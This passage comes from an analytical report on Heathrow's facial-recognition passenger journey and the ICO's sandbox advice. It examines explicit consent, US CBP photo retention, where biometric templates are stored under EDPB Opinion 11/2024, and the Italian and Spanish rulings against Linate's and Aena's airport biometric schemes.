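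The Court cited Article 49 when it explained why annulling Privacy Shield would not create a "legal vacuum". Lawyers disagreed about how much to rely on this remark. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2020) found it cryptic and argued that the article's derogations were too narrow to fill the gap. Von Danwitz, the judge who had prepared the case, discussed it at a conference in January 2021. Van Eijk and Zanfir-Fortuna then asked, in *Schrems II*, whether the derogations might be less restrictive than regulators had assumed.

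On the day the ICO published Heathrow's report, the European Data Protection Board's *Frequently Asked Questions on the judgment of the Court of Justice* (2020) confirmed that consent could still support a transfer to the United States. It repeated that the consent had to be explicit, specific to the transfer and informed about the risks.

British guidance still allows this approach. The ICO's *What are the exceptions?* requires much the same information as the European guidelines and does not say that transfers based on explicit consent must be occasional. The ICO updated its wider guidance on transfers in January 2026, and Freshfields' *UK ICO issues updated guidance on international transfers* still describes the exceptions as narrow.

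### How long CBP keeps the photographs

Passengers deciding whether to consent would need to know how long the United States keeps their photographs, which depends on nationality. According to its 2025 notice, US Customs and Border Protection deletes photographs of US citizens as soon as it has confirmed their citizenship, or within 12 hours if there is a technical fault. It keeps photographs of all foreigners, and of anyone TVS fails to match, for up to 14 days in one system. The Department of Homeland Security may keep photographs of "in-scope" foreigners in its biometric database for up to 75 years.

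When the Department of Homeland Security assessed TVS in 2018, "in-scope" covered most foreign visitors aged 14 to 79, with exemptions for diplomats and many Canadians. Since 26 December 2025, the department has been able to require photographs from all foreigners entering or leaving the country, including children, under its *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025). The 75-year limit still applies to non-citizens, according to Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025) and Biometric Update's *DHS finalizes rule expanding biometric entry exit to foreign visitors*, and for most British adults that means the rest of their lives. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, told Nextgov that CBP might later use the system for other purposes.

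Refusing the bag-drop check at Heathrow would not keep a traveller out of the database, however, since CBP also photographs foreign visitors when they arrive. The check would add an earlier image and could send CBP photographs of people who then missed their flight or decided not to travel.

CBP's conditions would also affect Heathrow's design. According to the Department of Homeland Security, airlines and airports that use TVS must delete the photographs immediately after sending them and allow CBP to audit this. But the APJ would use the same photograph as its reference for the boarding gate. Heathrow could perhaps delete the photograph and keep only the template, but it would have to confirm that CBP's conditions allowed this.

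### Advice, not approval

The ICO's conclusions were encouraging but heavily qualified. Heathrow appeared to be "on track" to begin automating passengers' journeys once it had settled how to collect explicit consent. It appeared feasible that Heathrow "may be able to" obtain valid consent through consent statements if it dealt with the outstanding risks. Heathrow also still had to agree roles with the airlines, resolve the questions about TVS, and keep weighing the benefits of face matching against the use of such sensitive data. "On track" can hardly refer to the timetable, since the rollout planned for summer 2019 had not begun and the pandemic had emptied the airports.

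The ICO gave Heathrow informal advice, not approval. It based this advice on a data-flow map, written outlines and conversations with Heathrow, and its report describes no inspection of the software or of a working system. The sandbox also offered limited assurance against enforcement action, but this was of little use to Heathrow, which left before launching anything.

In its November 2021 review of the pilot, the ICO thought it likely that fellow participants FutureFlow, which analysed financial transactions for signs of crime, and Tonic Analytics, which worked on road safety, had processed data securely and without breaking data protection law. It did not say this about Heathrow, which had no live processing for it to judge. The review gives only selected examples, so the omission is not a finding against the airport. It discusses Heathrow mainly for its lessons about airports, explicit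 consent and the difficulty of deciding who is a controller. The ICO said these lessons would affect its guidance on consent and facial recognition.

Law firms read the exit report as a warning about consent. Slaughter and May concluded that organisations would need clear procedures for explicit consent even if these made the service worse for customers. The firm thought that arriving at the airport half an hour before departure and passing through without speaking to anyone was still "some way off".

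The ICO's main recommendations concerned the whole industry. It said that airports have little influence over many of the rules they work under, because governments impose those rules directly on airlines, and that airports find it hard to test new forms of consent while keeping the terminal running. It therefore urged airports, ports and airlines to agree common standards for handling personal data in automated journeys. It also suggested that Heathrow and its partners consider a code of conduct under Article 40 of the GDPR. Trade associations and similar bodies draw up these codes and submit them to the regulator for approval, so a code would have had a formal standing that the exit report lacked.

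The ICO hoped that the industry would cooperate on this once the pandemic eased. Its 2021 review describes the code of practice that Jisc developed for universities but mentions neither a code nor common standards for airports. The ICO reported no progress on either recommendation in the first 16 months, though the industry may have worked on them later.

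## Storage, alternatives and later plans, 2020 to 2026

The ICO focused its sandbox advice on consent and responsibility. In the exit report, it set no limit on how long Heathrow could keep a passenger's template, did not test whether the scheme needed all the data it would collect, and did not describe what passengers who declined the APJ would do instead. It mentioned an opt-out and a fallback passport check only when discussing the US database.

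A well-written consent screen would not have filled these gaps, because the rules on minimisation, storage and security still apply when people agree to the processing, and their agreement is invalid if refusing would put them at a real disadvantage. British and European regulators have since published guidance on these issues, and the Italian and Spanish authorities have ruled against airport operators over similar systems.

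### How much data, and for how long

By the time a passenger left the bag drop, Heathrow's system would have handled at least four items: the photograph from the passport chip, the live photograph, and a template made from each. The boarding gate would need only the template of the live photograph. The gate camera would then produce another photograph and template, which the software would need only until it had compared them. A minimisation test would have required a reason for keeping each of these items.

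The ICO's guidance on biometric recognition (2024) now broadly expects organisations to set clear retention periods, regularly review their stored templates and delete those they no longer need, and consider whether they need the original image once they have a template. Keeping the image can be useful because, if someone steals a template, the organisation can cancel it and make a different one from the same photograph without asking the person to come back. This matters for a system that people use for years, but much less for a template that lasts a few hours, because Heathrow could photograph the passenger again or look at their passport.

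Storing facial biometric data for a long time is risky because passengers cannot change their faces as they would a password. The ICO warns that someone who obtained biometric data without permission could use it to link a person's records across databases, and could sometimes reconstruct what the person looks like.

For the APJ, the obvious time to delete the template was at boarding or shortly afterwards. Heathrow would also have needed a rule for passengers who missed their flight, and perhaps a short margin for complaints. Linate airport in Milan had such a margin in FaceBoarding, a system that let passengers use their face to pass the entrance to the security area and the boarding gate. It kept the data of passengers who enrolled for a single flight until 24 hours after take-off, partly to deal with complaints, according to the Italian data protection authority's final decision on the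 system, *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (Garante Privacy, 2026). Heathrow could have kept its record of a passenger's consent for longer, since that record need not include a face.

Two British airports publish retention periods, but neither is for a voluntary scheme. London Gatwick keeps images from the compulsory check on domestic and Common Travel Area flights for 48 hours. The check was not running when Gatwick updated the page giving this figure in February 2024, because the airport had suspended its flight connections service. Heathrow keeps security data, including search records, incident details and biometrics, for no longer than thirteen months, and gives no separate period for face images. This limit is not for the APJ, and thirteen months would be very hard to justify for a template with no use after boarding.

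### Where to store the template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered storage in detail in May 2024, after the French regulator pointed out that airports across the EU were testing very different designs. Its *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) covers security checkpoints, bag drops, boarding gates and passenger lounges. It compares four designs, mainly against the GDPR's requirements for security and for "data protection by design", which means building data protection principles into a system from the start.

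| Where the template is | Who holds the key | How the system matches | EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's phone or on paper | The airport, but only the passenger has the template | One face against one template | Compatible in principle, with safeguards |
| In an airport database | The passenger, with a second layer of encryption by the airport | One face against one template | Compatible in principle, with safeguards and a justified storage period |
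| In an airport database | The airport | One face against all enrolled passengers expected over several days | Incompatible |
| In an airline's cloud storage | The airline or its supplier | One face against many templates | Incompatible |

In the first design, the passenger enrols once and receives a template, for example inside an encrypted QR code. At the checkpoint, the passenger shows the code to a machine. The machine decrypts it, compares the template with a live picture and deletes the data, so the airport has no store of faces that could be stolen.

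The second design stores encrypted templates in a central database, but the airport cannot unlock one on its own because the key is in the passenger's QR code. The machine at the checkpoint sends the database a reference number, receives the encrypted template and unlocks it with the passenger's key. The French regulator's example kept templates for a year after the passenger's last flight. The EDPB had seen no justification for keeping them that long and recommended the shortest possible period, with passengers able to choose their own.

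The EDPB rejected the airport database with airport-held keys even though the airport would typically delete the data within 48 hours. It accepted that a short retention period reduces the risk, but noted that the operator could later change it. A single breach could expose a large number of people, and passengers would depend entirely on the operator's choices. The EDPB weighed these risks against a slight gain in convenience and speed, which it considered "relatively minor".

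An airport might dispute that last judgement, because Heathrow had predicted journeys up to a third shorter, which is more than a slight gain. But the EDPB also found that airports could achieve a similar result by less intrusive means, including the two designs it accepted. Even if the saving were large, an operator would have to show why those means were not good enough.

The exit report does not give enough detail to place Heathrow's bag-drop template in the table. It describes the gate comparing a new template with the one from the bag drop, which sounds like a one-to-one match, but the gate would first have to find the right template. The system could retrieve a single record if the passenger scanned a boarding pass, but if the passenger only looked at the camera, it would have to search the templates of everyone enrolled, or at least everyone enrolled for that flight. The report also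 does not identify who would hold the encryption key.

If Heathrow had held both the templates and the key, the APJ would have differed from both designs the EDPB accepted. With one-to-one matching, it would not have exactly matched the two rejected designs either, and the EDPB said it was assessing only those four. But the EDPB's main objections would still have applied, because a central store that the airport can unlock carries much the same risk from a breach however the software searches it.

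Heathrow could have adapted its plan to the first design fairly easily. The bag-drop machine could have put the template into an encrypted code, either on the passenger's phone or on paper, and kept no copy. Passengers would then have had to show the code at the gate, which is less smooth than walking past a camera but no harder than scanning a boarding pass. Anyone who lost the code could have shown a passport. The ICO points out that an organisation has less control over processing on other people's devices, such as phones, and may find it harder to spot security threats.

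The EDPB's opinion does not bind the UK, but its reasoning could influence a British decision because the UK GDPR comes from the same text as the EU GDPR. The ICO asks organisations to consider verification on the user's own device but does not prohibit central storage. The opinion excludes border control, so it cannot serve even as a comparison for the compulsory checks at Heathrow and Gatwick.

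### The ruling on Linate

Garante Privacy applied the opinion to Linate's operator, SEA. It ordered an urgent provisional halt to FaceBoarding in its *Provvedimento dell'11 settembre 2025* (2025) and declared the processing unlawful in March 2026.

SEA had argued that its system only partly resembled the airport database the EDPB rejected. SEA kept identity details, boarding passes and templates in separate databases, and passengers who enrolled through the app kept a digital travel credential on their phones. Inspectors who visited in July 2025 found that this credential contained the passenger's document details and a selfie, but not the template, which was on SEA's central system. SEA had told app users in its privacy notice that the template stayed only on their smartphone. It had encrypted the identity and boarding-pass data but not the templates.

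The regulator also objected to FaceBoarding's long-term programme, which kept templates for up to 12 months. Of the 24,550 people who had enrolled by the end of July 2025, 22,212 had chosen this option, but their choice did not make the retention period lawful.

When SEA Milan Airports announced the suspension, it described the opinion as non-binding and stressed that passengers had used the service voluntarily. SEA was right that the opinion was not binding, but several of the regulator's findings did not depend on it. The inaccurate privacy notice and the missing encryption would have been serious faults under any storage design. SEA encrypted the templates on 9 September 2025, two days before the regulator ordered the halt, and had deleted all the data by 8 October.

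SEA also complained that Garante Privacy had inspected its face recognition in June 2023 without raising any violation. The regulator replied that the inspection concerned a limited pilot with a different supplier and architecture. Airports should therefore be careful about applying a regulator's encouraging comments on one design to the next, and the same caution would apply to Heathrow's sandbox advice.

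### Whether face matching was necessary

An organisation has to decide whether it needs templates before choosing where to store them. The ICO requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of a project's risks and how to reduce them, before using biometric recognition. At the planning stage, they must ask what alternatives they have considered and whether any could reasonably meet their needs less intrusively. The exit report did not mention an impact assessment for the APJ.

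Heathrow had at least two alternatives to compare. One was to put more airline staff on the manual passport check, which might have relieved much of the queueing. Another was to read the passport chip again at the gate and compare its photograph with the passenger. Heathrow would then not have had to store a template between the two checks, although this would still have involved face matching. But passengers would have had to take out their passports a second time, which Heathrow wanted to avoid.

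The EDPB adds that if nobody currently checks a passenger's identity document at a checkpoint, a face check there would collect more data than before and break the minimisation rule. The APJ would have avoided this problem at the bag drop, where staff already checked passports, and at any boarding gate where they did the same. Heathrow's original idea of using faces at security lanes would have been harder to defend if staff there looked only at boarding passes.

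Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* records a fine of €10,043,002 against Aena, Spain's state-owned airport operator, for a poor impact assessment. The fine is dated 6 November 2025 and was issued under Article 35 of the GDPR, which governs these assessments. Aena had run biometric boarding pilots since 2019, with more than 62,000 registered users, and suspended them in June 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*, the Spanish regulator found that Aena had not shown why it needed biometrics when it could have used QR codes, digital boarding passes or document scans. These are not perfect substitutes, since a QR code alone does not prove that the person holding it is the ticketed passenger, but Aena was responsible for making that argument in its assessment.

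The regulator also criticised Aena's central storage, its search of each face against many templates, and its unclear information about how long it kept the data, but it fined Aena over the impact assessment. Enforcement Tracker's summary suggests that Aena did no assessment before the programmes began, but Aena (2025) said that it had prepared assessments beforehand and that the regulator considered them inadequate. MLex's *Spanish airport manager AENA fined more than €10m* (2025), which summarises the regulator's statement, supports Aena's description of the dispute.

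Aena called the breach formal, said that no data had leaked and that passengers had given informed consent, and announced an appeal. The absence of a leak is relevant to how much harm the pilots did, but it does not refute the charge that Aena failed to examine the risks properly before starting them.

### What happens to passengers who refuse

The ICO requires organisations that rely on consent to offer a suitable alternative, and to let people refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. In its example, which is close to Heathrow's case, a gym chain wants to replace swipe cards with face recognition to make entry quicker and easier. Explicit consent is the only condition available to the chain, so it lets members enter a PIN instead.

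The airport's equivalent of the PIN is a passport check by staff, which is a less equal alternative. Typing a PIN takes a few seconds, whereas staffed passport checks caused the queues that Heathrow wanted to remove. If airlines cut staff as more passengers used the cameras, those who refused could wait longer than before the scheme began. A passenger who agrees to a face scan because the other queue might make them miss their flight has not consented freely.

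The EDPB gives "significantly longer delays" as an example of a detriment that would make consent invalid. It also rules out incentives, extra costs and "additional advantages in return". Although the last phrase could be read to cover faster passage, the EDPB presumably did not mean to forbid the time that the technology itself saves, because it accepted in principle two designs intended to speed passengers through the airport. The more workable reading is that an airport may not reward consent with something extra or let the ordinary route deteriorate. Neither regulator has said how much longer the ordinary route may take before the difference is too great.

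Heathrow would have needed a good staffed route in any case, because face recognition sometimes rejects the right person. The ICO warns that errors can be more frequent for some groups and that some disabled people may be unable to use a biometric system. A slow alternative would penalise these passengers for the system's shortcomings, even though they had not refused to use it.

More passengers at Linate may use the ordinary route than FaceBoarding. About 3.29 million passengers travelled on the routes where FaceBoarding was available, and 24,550 people enrolled, or about 0.75% of that total. This percentage somewhat understates use, because a frequent flyer could enrol once and then count as a passenger many times. Even so, it is far below the 64% of passengers who said they would share biometric data for a better journey in the airline survey Heathrow quoted in 2018.

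Passengers who refuse also have a right not to have their faces scanned. Three of the 12 entrances to Linate's security area were open to both enrolled and unenrolled passengers, and the cameras made a face template of everyone who passed through. SEA said it had put up signs and that the system deleted the templates of unenrolled passengers in less than 1.5 seconds. Garante Privacy held that even this brief use counted as processing and had no legal basis.

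This would have been a problem at Heathrow's boarding gates if enrolled and unenrolled passengers had shared them. The EDPB's solution is either a separate, clearly marked lane or a camera that stays off until a consenting passenger takes a positive action. Scanning a boarding pass could have been that action. The gate would have read the pass, checked whether its holder had enrolled, and switched on the camera only if so. The ICO had rejected the scan as a way of giving explicit consent, but here the passenger would already have consented at the bag drop.

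### Heathrow's trials and spending plans

British Airways resumed face matching at Heathrow after the pandemic, with a trial on flights to Malaga in 2022. The airline had anticipated this move to international flights when it introduced its domestic gates. Heathrow included biometrics in its investment plan for 2022 to 2026, and has proposed spending £160 million on passenger automation between 2027 and 2031. That is more than three times the £50 million it announced in 2018, although the two programmes may not cover the same equipment. The contactless border gates launched in October 2026 are a separate government system for arriving passengers.

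A budget for automation does not determine where Heathrow would store templates or how many staff would remain for passengers who refuse facial recognition. Staffing could affect the financial case as well as the legal one. If the expected savings depend on removing staffed passport checks, the cost of keeping a good alternative would reduce those savings.

Heathrow's security privacy notice of June 2026 mentions biometric cameras and face recognition systems, but it does not describe an optional service at bag drops or boarding gates. It does not list consent among Heathrow's legal grounds, or withdrawing consent among passengers' rights. The notice therefore does not show that an optional scheme was running. A scheme of the kind the ICO advised would need a separate notice and a request for explicit consent.
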